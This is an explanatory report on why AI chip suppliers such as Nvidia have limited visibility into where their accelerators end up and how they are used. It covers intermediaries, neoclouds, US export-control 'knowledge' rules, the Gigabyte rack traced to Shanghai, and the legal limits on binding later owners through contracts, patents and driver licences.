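# How resale, cloud rental and smuggling limit what AI chip suppliers can see about end use

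## What a chip supplier would have to see

AI accelerators are chips built for training and running AI models. They perform thousands of simple arithmetic operations at once on large blocks of numbers, and this arithmetic is most of the work in a neural network. Nvidia, an American company whose accelerators include the H100 and the B200, dominates the market, and AMD is a well-known rival. Both are chip suppliers, meaning they design and sell accelerators. Other companies manufacture the chips, mostly in Taiwan.

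Training the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of AI chips, and few companies can supply them. That makes chip sales an obvious place to set rules for AI development, and the US government already restricts which countries and companies may buy. A supplier could in principle also set its own rules, selling only to buyers who accept conditions meant to make AI development safer. Its ability to enforce those conditions would depend first on end-use visibility, meaning how much it can learn after the sale about where a chip is, who is using it and for what.

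### The companies in between

A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone runs a model on it. Server makers such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build Nvidia's chips into servers. They sell the servers to data-centre operators, either directly or through intermediaries (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). Some intermediaries are distributors, which buy chips or servers to resell.

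More companies become involved after delivery. A landlord may own the building and provide space, power and cooling, while a cloud company owns the servers inside and rents out time on them over the internet. Young cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators are called neoclouds. The cloud company's customer is the tenant. The tenant is often the end user, the person or organisation whose work runs on the chip, but it can also rent its share to somebody else.

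Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. Large cloud companies and AI model makers appear in both groups, while neocloud builders, ordinary enterprises and public bodies appear only as indirect customers. A single direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue that year. So Nvidia has contracts with some of the largest users of its chips, and it can see least about neoclouds and the tenants who rent from them.

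### Four facts about one chip

To follow a chip, a supplier would need to know four things: its location, its holder (the company that owns it or has physical control of it), its end user, and its end use (the work the chip does). With an accelerator, unlike a home computer, knowing one of these may not reveal the others, as an invented example shows.

A chip supplier sells an accelerator to a server maker in Taiwan. The server maker builds the accelerator into a server and sells it to a neocloud, which installs the server in a rented hall in Johor, Malaysia, and rents it to a firm registered in Dubai.

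On the day of the sale, the supplier has a serial number and the server maker's address. Suppose software on the server later reports that it is in a data center whose landlord has a dozen customers. The supplier still can't tell who holds the chip, because any of them could have it and a server can change owners without being moved. An auditor could identify the holder, say a neocloud, by visiting, reading the serial number off the machine and checking the neocloud's purchase papers. But the neocloud does no AI work of its own. Its customers log in from anywhere, and only its own records show that, for example, a firm in Dubai has had this server since March.

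If the neocloud hands over those records, the supplier learns the customer's name. That customer may be the end user, a reseller of computing time, or a front for a company in another country. Even if the supplier can identify the end user, it still doesn't know whether that firm is running a customer-service chatbot or training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. The neocloud may not know either, since it does not ordinarily inspect what its customers run on the machines they rent.

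End use is also hard to see because a large training run is spread over so many chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 40% of that is a reasonable guess at what it achieves in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip would then complete roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips. Someone who could watch everything on the Johor chip would see one part in 32,000 of that run. To recognise the run, they would have to know which other chips were working on the same model, possibly in other buildings and under other tenants' names.

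A supplier may learn these facts in a different order. When a well-known AI company announces a new model, the end user and end use become public, but the location of the chips may still be secret.

Sometimes even the chips' location is unknown. In early 2025 Singapore was investigating several people accused of misleading suppliers about the end users of servers made by Dell and Super Micro. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The law minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters that "we do not know for certain at this point" whether they had then gone on to another country, and would say only that they "may contain Nvidia chips". Sales records were also a poor guide to location. Gao and Hawkins report that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, while a senior official there said that chips shipped to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

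### Safety conditions and the facts they need

A safety condition is a term that a supplier voluntarily sets on the sale or use of its chips to make AI development safer. How much the supplier has to see depends on the condition, and three examples cover most of the range.

A supplier might forbid resale to parties it has not approved. To enforce that, it must know who holds the chips for as long as the condition lasts, but it does not need to know who logs in to use them. Location is useful mainly as a clue, since a server that has moved may also have changed hands.

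A supplier might also forbid cloud companies to rent its chips to unnamed users. The cloud company can collect users' identities but the supplier cannot, so the supplier would be relying on the cloud company's know-your-customer check, which covers who a customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do. Even an honest cloud company can get this wrong if the customer is a front for someone else.

The most ambitious of the three would forbid training above a set size unless the developer has carried out safety tests. The supplier would need to know the end use, added up over every chip in the training run. It would also need to know whether the developer did the tests and what the results were, which it could not learn by monitoring chips.

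Nvidia does not appear to impose any safety condition today. This finding does not cover AMD or the smaller suppliers, whose contracts could contain unreported terms. The closest Nvidia has come is a remark by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in October 2026. Asked in a Bloomberg interview whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, he answered, "It's a hypothetical, but yes", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He added that Nvidia would talk to the company first, that it does not run other people's companies, and that its technology is general-purpose. He also thinks current fears about AI safety are overblown.

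This is a statement of willingness that neither defines "unsafe" nor provides any way of checking. It could work against a famous developer that buys directly from Nvidia and does something alarming in public. It would do nothing about the tenant in Dubai, because Nvidia would not know that the tenant existed.

What Nvidia and its sellers do impose is a growing set of conditions about China:

- In July 2026 Nvidia cut its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips by more than half and added a white list, with tougher vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia builds a white list*.
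- By early November it was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, says that Nvidia passed this on by word of mouth, for new contracts only, and had never imposed such a restriction before. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.
- Later that month, companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese tenants. The account, in Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, goes back to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC.
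- On November 30 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the location and identity of its products, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports.

These four conditions are meant to comply with US policy on China or stay ahead of it, so none is a safety condition. They show that the industry is willing to set terms about who may hold the chips and who may use them. The 51% rule went further than the law at the time, since US export controls did not yet bar foreign data centres from renting computing power to Chinese companies. But Washington was pressing to close that route, so the rule is weak evidence of what a supplier would do without government pressure. All four conditions concern the chips' location, holder or end user, and none restricts what anyone trains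 on them.

### US export controls and the meaning of "knowledge"

Most of what is known about tracking chips comes from US export controls, which have limited sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022 and have the longest enforcement record of any restriction on AI chip buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a seller needs a licence for goods on the Commerce Control List depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. In January 2026, for example, Newsday reported that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China but not its more advanced Blackwell chips.

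These rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A "reexport" is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" is a change of user or use inside one foreign country. The rules cover both, and they also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the invented chip could fall under them without entering the United States. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user other than the one declared or permitted.

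BIS's *Part 772*, the regulations' list of definitions, defines a "proscribed person" as a person or company that may not receive the goods in question without authorisation, such as a company on the government's Entity List. In May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed that a seller of advanced AI chips needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is.

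The legal term "end-user" is narrower than the everyday one. According to a glossary from UA Little Rock, a university in Arkansas, it excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries but can include the purchaser. A cloud company that bought chips for its own data centre could therefore count as the end-user instead of its tenants. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it narrowed that exemption only in November 2026, with a rule on remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

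Many licence requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. In law, this includes certainty or near certainty about a fact, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", in the definition that the Export Law Blog quotes. The authorities can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A seller who suspects that a Malaysian buyer is a front, and deliberately doesn't ask, may well "know" it in law. Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog at New York University, treats awareness of a high probability as fully equal to actual knowledge.

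BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", but Carlson and Huneke (2025) still explain the old wording. The Export Law Blog points out that the definition does not settle whether a company knows everything that each of its employees knows. This matters a great deal for a large supplier, because a salesperson in Singapore may have a very good idea of where the servers are going.

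The main difference between export controls and a supplier's own safety condition is enforcement. Wilfully violating export controls is a crime, and US prosecutors have charged several senior employees of Super Micro with smuggling around $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, as Stan notes. Investigators can seize records and question people under threat of punishment. A supplier enforcing its own condition can only ask questions, write audit rights into a contract, sue a buyer who breaks the contract, and stop selling. The knowledge standard also gives a seller under export controls a reason to follow up a suspicion, whereas a supplier that never checks its own safety condition faces no legal penalty and risks little beyond embarrassment.

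The export-control record is a good guide to what suppliers could see under a safety condition, because a front company in a purchase order hides the same facts whatever the purpose of the rule. It is a less reliable guide to whether buyers would comply, and could lead us to expect either too much compliance or too little. Buyers who evade export controls despite the risk of prison would hardly be deterred by a contract clause. But a safety condition would not shut a whole country out of the market, and a developer that could keep its chips by running some tests would have much less reason to cheat. The record has the least evidence about the condition on large training runs, because enforcement so far has mostly concerned where chips went and who got them.

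## How chips are sold through server makers and distributors

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through other companies, not directly to the organisations that use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. This means Nvidia doesn't have to build every server or collect payment in every country. It also splits one sale into several, and a different company holds the records of each.

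### The paperwork behind one order

Suppose the invented neocloud in Johor wants ten more racks, each with 72 chips. It orders them from a distributor in Singapore. The distributor orders from a server maker in Taiwan, which buys 720 chips from the chip supplier. The goods pass back down this chain, and each company has a sales contract only with its neighbours.

Nvidia's contracts with its partners are mostly private, so the table below shows usual practice in the hardware trade. A particular deal may differ.

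| Step | Record | Who keeps it | Does the chip supplier get it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip supplier sells to server maker | Purchase order, invoice, serial number of each chip | Both companies | Yes |
| Server maker builds the racks | List matching chips to racks by serial number | Server maker | Usually only if it asks, or if a chip comes back for repair |
| Server maker sells to distributor | Purchase order, rack serial numbers, end-user statement | Both companies | Not automatically |
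| Racks cross a border | Customs declaration, export licence if the law requires one | Exporter, importer and governments | No |
| Distributor sells to neocloud | Invoice, delivery note, sales report | Distributor | Only if the distributor reports to it |
| Neocloud installs the racks | Warranty registration, repair requests | Usually the server maker | Only if the fault is in the chip |

The most important record for tracing chips is the list that matches them to racks. Server makers buy chips in bulk for many customers, so without that list the chip supplier can trace a serial number only as far as a factory in Taiwan. The supplier also has to trust whoever keeps the list, and US prosecutors have accused senior employees of one server maker, Super Micro, of taking part in smuggling.

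The end-user statement is the only sales document that deals directly with use. In it, the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what. US export rules require exporters to keep such documents for five years so that government inspectors can check them, but the server maker has no general duty to send the chip supplier a copy. The statement's accuracy also depends on what the buyer knows. In the Johor order, it would probably name the neocloud, since nobody further up the chain has dealt with the Dubai firm that will rent the racks.

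Distributors commonly send their suppliers regular reports of what they sold and to whom, because suppliers pay rebates based on those reports. When a distributor buys servers from a server maker, the report would go to the server maker rather than the chip supplier. A warranty provides information about a chip only when something breaks and the owner asks for help, and the owner of a diverted rack has good reason to avoid contacting the company.

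Some customs records become public. Reuters used data from ImportGenius, a company that sells trade records, to identify server makers that had supplied one Indonesian importer of Nvidia hardware (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). A chip supplier could buy the same data and learn who imported a shipment, but not what the importer did with it.

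Nvidia appears to know more about its indirect buyers than it could learn from this paperwork alone. Its report for the quarter to July 26, 2026 (Nvidia, 2026) divides data-centre revenue between hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and all other buyers. That quarter, Nvidia moved one company into the hyperscaler group and revised the earlier figures to match, which it could do only if it knew how much that company had bought. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, assumes in its *Methodology* that Nvidia's figures for hyperscalers include what they buy through server makers. If so, server makers must be telling Nvidia who many of their customers are.

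Nvidia can also stop an order because of the buyer's country before the server ships. In November 2026, Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

All of this concerns the buyer and country declared at the time of sale. Gao and Hawkins note that Nvidia reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro in 2024 to audit customers in Southeast Asia to find out whether they still had their servers. Nvidia needed the server makers' help because the server makers had the contracts with those customers.

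### How partner programmes vet resellers

A reseller that wants official supply and better prices usually joins a supplier's partner programme. The supplier typically asks for company registration papers, the owners' names, credit references and a description of the business. It checks the names against sanctions lists. It may also ask for a sales plan and for staff who have passed its technical courses, and it often ranks partners in tiers by how much they sell.

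After approval, a partner typically has to renew its membership, keep its staff trained and report its sales. The contract usually forbids sales that break export law, and may let the supplier inspect the partner's books. Many programmes also offer deal registration, in which a reseller tells the supplier who the customer is before the sale in return for a better price or protection from rival resellers. Deal registration is probably the most useful part of a partner programme for learning about end use, because the supplier gets the customer's name while it can still refuse the order.

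But the reseller provides that name, and suppliers designed these programmes mainly to sell more hardware. The initial check covers the reseller's solvency, competence and legal standing, but reveals little about its future customers. A large order moves a partner up a tier, even though an investigator might see it as a warning sign. Approval can also reassure others in the trade. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over possible diversion, describes itself as a "premier business partner of Nvidia", according to Tom's Hardware.

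A supplier could use its deal-registration form to apply a safety condition, with little extra work, by adding a question about the customer's AI work. As with the information it collects now, the answers would be reliable only when the reseller knew the facts and reported them honestly.

### Why a billing address is not a destination

Nvidia's published sales by country are a poor guide to where its chips are. It used to count revenue by billing location, which explains Singapore's outsized share of its earlier figures. According to its annual report, it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, but the end customer and the shipping location may be different.

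Nvidia's sales figures by customer headquarters don't show where its chips end up. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reports $60.1 billion from customers with headquarters in the United States, $27.0 billion from Taiwan, $7.9 billion from China including Hong Kong, and $1.3 billion from everywhere else. Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia all fall into that last group, which makes up only about 1% of the total. Yet projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

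The figures assign each sale to the place where the direct customer has its headquarters. If Nvidia were the supplier in the Johor order, the sale would appear under Taiwan, where the server maker is based. Chips that an American cloud company bought for its data centre in Malaysia would appear under the United States. The China figure could include chips in servers that a Chinese manufacturer built for buyers elsewhere, and it would miss chips that reached China through a Malaysian front company.

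Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion in revenue in 2025, up 72% in a year, according to company accounts reported by the Financial Times and cited by TechSpot. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 shows only $4.3 billion from customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China. The periods may not match exactly, but the main reason for the gap is that the subsidiary's accounts record sales by the Nvidia company that made them, while the annual report sorts them by the customer's headquarters. The subsidiary also books some of Nvidia's Taiwan and China revenue. Neither figure measures how many chips are in Singapore.

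Nvidia's internal records are more informative than its published ones because it has to know where to deliver its chips, but the delivery address may be a factory. Chip suppliers record revenue when they deliver to the immediate customer, which can be a server assembler, as Epoch AI points out. It can then take weeks or months before the chips are running in a data centre. When Nvidia books the sale, the server maker may not yet have decided which customer will get which chip.

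There are now doubts about this first delivery too. The newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026), in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, reports that Nvidia said in December 2026 it was re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had complied with US rules. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion, or about 26%, of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, but Nvidia did not say how much of that it was re-checking. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that Nvidia also missed the deadline for its October-quarter report after finding material weaknesses in its financial controls, and that its board is investigating possible breaches of export rules. Nvidia says the weaknesses caused no misstatement of its past accounts.

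### The Gigabyte trace

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a server system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was in a data centre in Shanghai, although US rules restrict exports of such chips to China. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the system. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies it as a GB300 NVL72, a rack whose 72 chips work together as one machine.

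Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The rack was security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). That would explain why the serial numbers were recorded, since a lender wants to know which machine it can seize.

Three days later, Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers to machines it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. According to AsiaOne, the company did not name the customer, said the machines should not have been in Shanghai, and could not explain how they got there.

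The trace showed who first bought the rack from Gigabyte, which country the buyer was in and that the sale took place in roughly late 2025. That date puts the sale after the United States tightened its export rules in November 2023. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro, but it could not establish whether the resellers had bought them before the rules changed.

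How the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai is still unknown. The customer may have been a front from the start, it may have resold the rack to a local firm that moved it on, or somebody may have stolen it. Gigabyte said it would halt shipments immediately if it found that the customer had breached their agreement. The trace also did not show who used the rack in Shanghai or what they ran on it. The evidence that the rack was in Shanghai comes from the Chinese documents, because Gigabyte's records could confirm only the sale.

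The trace came so late because Gigabyte's sales records show who bought a machine but not where it is now. Gigabyte can look up the buyer from a serial number, but the entry isn't updated after delivery, so someone had to come across the rack, or a document describing it, first. In this case that took a loan and a news investigation, about a year after the sale. Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same customer after the one Bloomberg traced.

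Gigabyte took its precautions at or before the sale. It required customers to give written assurances against diversion and told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. According to EconoTimes, it also said that the racks went to Malaysia under an export licence, so some government had presumably accepted that destination. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that a vendor cannot tell from a signed pledge where a rack goes after it ships.

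Nvidia would have needed one more step than Gigabyte, because it could have used its own serial numbers to trace the chips only as far as Gigabyte, and would then have needed Gigabyte's records to trace them to Malaysia. A supplier could use the same method to enforce a safety condition against resale if the server maker cooperated and somebody found the chips first. The method wouldn't help enforce a condition on training, because a developer can break that condition while the chips stay where the seller delivered them.

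### How much of the market is out of sight

Three direct customers brought in 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, or 44% together, according to Nvidia. Nvidia does not name them in these figures, and a direct customer can be a server maker that sells to hundreds of others. This concentration does make tracing easier in one way. If a handful of server makers build most of the racks, a supplier needs access only to their records to link most of its chips to a first buyer.

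Nvidia's revenue split between hyperscalers and other customers is a better measure of how many buyers it would have to watch. In the October 2026 quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue, and AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Customers other than hyperscalers therefore made up 44% of the revenue. In the July quarter their share was 45%, up from 41% a year earlier.

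Ownership of the chips appears more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure is higher than Nvidia's partly because it includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, to which Nvidia's conditions would not apply. Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies accounted for over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, falling to about 53% in the quarter to January 2026. Microsoft was the largest buyer in 2025, at about 21%, followed by Meta at about 13%.

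Epoch AI's figures are estimates from revenue, analysts' reports and capital spending, and nobody has counted the chips. They do not cover every owner or track which country the chips are in, and the main figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Still, both these estimates and Nvidia's own accounts indicate that more than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales go to a few companies that Nvidia knows well.

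The other 44% of Nvidia's data-centre sales includes neoclouds, government-backed projects, research laboratories and ordinary companies that run their own machines. The largest neocloud is CoreWeave, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, and the others include Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and at least dozens of smaller ones, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave and Nebius are well known, and both were already receiving Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks in November. The share of sales that Nvidia can barely see is therefore smaller than 44%, but the published figures don't show how much smaller.

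If Nvidia takes in $40,000 per chip, including networking equipment, the $47.5 billion in sales to these buyers represents about 1.2 million chips in one quarter. The 90-day training run that would take about 32,000 H100s needs only about 14,000 Blackwell chips, which are each a little more than twice as fast. A developer could therefore get enough chips for that run from slightly more than 1% of the quarter's sales to these buyers.

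Nvidia is also becoming more involved with some of its customers, which could give it more information about them. Under agreements introduced in mid-2026, selected AI clouds buy its equipment and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from them, typically for six years. Nvidia says these commitments, which totaled $36 billion by late July, shrink as other customers use the capacity, and that it may receive a share of the rental revenue. To apply these terms, Nvidia has to know how much capacity other customers have rented, but not necessarily who they are.

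Nvidia can know much more about end use in the largest deals. It is guaranteeing part of the lease and power payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that will be leased to OpenAI under 20-year leases. The campus will house only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia will know the location and the tenant before the chips arrive.

The export-control record mostly concerns smaller buyers, because hyperscalers' data centres are already full of their owners' machines and are of little use to smugglers. A condition against resale would also be hardest to apply to these smaller buyers. A condition on large training runs would mostly affect a few well-known developers, and the chips they use are largely in the part of the market that Nvidia can see. Even there, knowing who owns the chips is not enough to identify who is using them. Other companies own the vast majority of the computing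 power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, all of which also rent to other customers.

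## Which conditions bind later owners and what a supplier can withhold

Suppose the chip supplier in the Johor example sells its chips on condition that nobody resells them without its approval, then learns that the neocloud has sold a rack to an unapproved company. The supplier can sue, or it can withhold something the companies involved still need. Suing may not help much, because the supplier's only sales contract is with the server maker in Taiwan.

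### Why a sales contract stops at the first buyer

A contract normally binds only those who agree to it. Land is the main exception. A landowner who sells a plot can attach a rule to it, such as a ban on hunting, that binds every later owner. Lawyers call such a rule a servitude. D'Onfro (2024), in *Contract-Wrapped Property*, explains that for nearly two centuries American courts have, with few exceptions, refused to allow servitudes on movable goods.

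In one of D'Onfro's examples, rose growers sell bushes to a florist, who promises not to sell the roses in the growers' home state. The florist sells some there anyway, to a wedding planner who knows about the promise. The growers can sue the florist for breach of contract, but they have no contract with the planner. They could sue the planner for interfering with their contract with the florist, but they would have to show that the planner knew about that contract, intentionally brought about the breach and caused them damage. Even then, the court would probably award money rather than order the planner to stop.

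A chip supplier would struggle to prove all this. A company that bought a rack through two intermediaries can plausibly claim that it never saw the original contract. Damage would be even harder to prove, because a breach of a safety condition mainly puts other people at risk, and the supplier has already been paid for the chip. The supplier would also struggle to prove damage if it sued its own first buyer. It could write a fixed payment per chip for a breach into the contract, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty.

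Courts have had practical reasons for this rule, since buyers would otherwise have to investigate the history of everything they bought. In 1907 a drug manufacturer sued a discount reseller that knew about the manufacturer's price restrictions but had never agreed to them, and a federal appeals court held that knowledge alone did not bind the reseller.

The rule is weakening. Tamko, a maker of roofing shingles, has repeatedly held homeowners to terms on the packaging of shingles their roofers bought. D'Onfro considers this trend a mistake, while Klerman and Bechtold's *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited* argues that sellers should be able to bind later owners, with registries and new technology to warn buyers. AI chips would suit such a system fairly well because they carry serial numbers and are expensive enough that looking one up before buying would be little trouble. But a supplier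 can't count on American courts to bind later owners today, and even if they did, a court in Malaysia or China would not have to follow them.

### Passing terms down the chain

Suppliers usually try to bind later owners with a flow-down clause, in which each buyer promises to obey a term and to write both promises into its own resale contracts. Under Nvidia's software licence for business customers, each customer must have enforceable agreements with its own end users that protect Nvidia at least as well as the licence does, and must help Nvidia investigate and resolve breaches.

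In the Johor order, the supplier would need the server maker, the distributor and the neocloud to repeat the term in their own contracts. If the distributor leaves it out, the neocloud has not agreed to it. The supplier can then complain only to the server maker, which may have done everything it agreed to.

The supplier can struggle to enforce a term even when every contract in the chain repeats it. Each company can ordinarily sue only its own customer, so the supplier would depend on the distributor to sue the neocloud, which may be one of the distributor's best customers. The contracts can let the supplier sue directly, but that right is of little use against a front company with no assets. Chips can also change hands without a sale. The rack in Shanghai was security for a loan, and a lender that seized it might never have agreed to the supplier's terms.

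A supplier could require the neocloud to sign a separate agreement with it before the server maker ships. The supplier would then have a direct claim against the company that first installs the chips, but it would still have no contract with the next buyer.

### What the Lexmark ruling took away

Patent law once gave American suppliers a way around this problem. A patent owner can sue anyone who uses its invention without permission, even if they have no contract with each other. From 1992, the federal appeals court that handles patent cases let patent owners keep part of this power after a sale if they clearly stated restrictions when they sold the product.

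The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* on May 30, 2017. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at full price without restrictions, or for about 20% less to customers who agreed to use each cartridge once and return it (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales*, 2017). Impression Products refurbished and resold used cartridges, including the discounted ones. Lexmark sued Impression Products for patent infringement and lost.

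The Court, which Mann quotes at length in *Federal Circuit loses again*, reasoned that an owner's right to use and resell a product exists independently of patent law. A patent adds only a right to stop other people from doing so, and the patent owner gives up that right over an item by selling it. The seller therefore cannot use patent rights to enforce a restriction on the item's later use.

The Court also considered the effect on trade. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a shop that repairs and resells used cars, which can do business because it knows it can sell any car it owns. Restrictions would be worse for buyers of modern products, since a single smartphone might involve 250,000 patents.

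Lexmark's supporters argued that if patent owners can impose restrictions through licences, they should also be able to impose them through sales. The Court answered that a licence transfers rights rather than goods, and a patent owner may transfer only some of its rights. But when a licensed manufacturer makes a sale that its licence permits, the patent rights in that item end just as if the patent owner had sold it.

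The justices applied the same rule to sales abroad, with only Justice Ginsburg dissenting on that point. A chip supplier that sells to a server maker in Taiwan therefore gives up its American patent rights in those chips. Under the ruling, the supplier can still sue a buyer that breaks its contract, but it can't use its patents to enforce the contract's terms against later owners.

Ropes & Gray suggest that sellers consider licensing products instead of selling them. A chip supplier could similarly lease its chips and remain their owner, which would give it a stronger claim to get them back. But it would wait years for money it now receives on delivery, and it would still need a Chinese court's help to recover a rack from Shanghai.

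Other countries differ mainly in which sales end a supplier's patent rights. According to MLex, a sale abroad ends them in China, India, Canada, Australia and the United Arab Emirates, and in Singapore except for medicines. In the European Union, only a sale within the European Economic Area ends them, so a supplier may still be able to use European patents against chips first sold elsewhere.

English courts traditionally treated the buyer of a patented product as having an implied licence to use and resell it, unless the seller made clear at the time of sale that the buyer could not. The Competition Law Association (2014) traces this approach to the Victorian case *Betts v Willmott*. Australia abandoned it in 2020 by four votes to three, as HSF Kramer's *Doctrine of implied licence exhausted in Australia* (2020) reports. Mondaq's *Death of the implied licence* notes that this brought Australia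 largely into line with the United States and away from the United Kingdom. Patent restrictions therefore have most force in Europe, so they do little to control chips moving through Southeast Asia to China.

### Why software licences reach further

An accelerator needs a driver, the program through which a computer's operating system sends it work. Nvidia sells its chips but only licenses its drivers, and it keeps the copyright in them. Copying a copyrighted program requires permission, and in 1993 a US appeals court held that running a program copies it into the computer's memory. Each later owner of a chip therefore needs a licence for the driver, even if it never dealt with Nvidia.

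D'Onfro describes how sellers can use software in this way to attach conditions to objects that ordinary sales law would leave unrestricted. Legal scholars have heavily criticised the 1993 ruling, and another appeals court held in 2008 that some temporary copies are too brief to count under copyright law. Companies still attach licences to products that contain software.

A driver licence can even apply to a cloud company's tenants. Nvidia (2018) wrote the cloud licence for its data-centre driver as an agreement with the person using a virtual machine, a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Under such a licence, the Dubai firm renting the Johor servers would have a contract with the chip supplier. The supplier still wouldn't know the firm's name, because the cloud company preinstalls the driver.

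It is unclear how much a software licence would help a supplier enforce a safety condition. Courts have struggled to decide whether breaking any term of a licence infringes copyright, or whether some terms are only contractual promises. A ban on resale, or on large training runs without safety tests, has little to do with copying a driver, so a court might treat it as only a contractual promise. Nvidia has also released one layer of its Linux driver as open source, although its chips still depend on firmware and other programs it controls.

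Nvidia's software licence for business customers already requires them to follow its "Trustworthy AI" terms. This requirement is closer to a safety condition than any known term of its chip sales, but it covers how people use certain Nvidia software, not who may have the chips. Nvidia's drivers have a separate licence without this requirement.

### The GeForce data-centre ban

Nvidia has used a driver licence to restrict where people run its chips. GeForce is its range of chips for gaming computers, and Titan was a more powerful range for enthusiasts. Both can do some of the same work as its data-centre chips for much less money. By January 2018, Nvidia had changed the licence for GeForce and Titan drivers to forbid "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, the work behind cryptocurrencies. The older licence containing this exception also barred people from using the software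 to provide commercial hosting services.

Nvidia's licence banned owners from running its driver for GeForce chips in a data centre. They could still install the chips there, but in practice the ban came close to prohibiting their use there. Nvidia did not define "datacenter" in the licence, so it was unclear whether a university's server room counted.

There is no well-known case of Nvidia suing anyone over the ban. This is weak evidence that Nvidia never enforced it, because the licence sends most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, and a warning letter may have been enough for some companies. But online marketplaces such as Vast.ai have openly rented out GeForce chips for years, including chips in data centres. Nvidia could find many of these offers with a web search, so difficulty in detecting breaches does not explain why they continue.

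Nvidia's current driver licence, dated February 2025, still bans the use of GeForce and Titan drivers in data centres, but no longer makes an exception for blockchain. It allows these drivers only on hardware that the user owns. Nvidia also requires users of its drivers to obey export laws and to provide information it reasonably requests to check their compliance. A supplier could use a similar clause to ask about training runs if it knew which users to ask.

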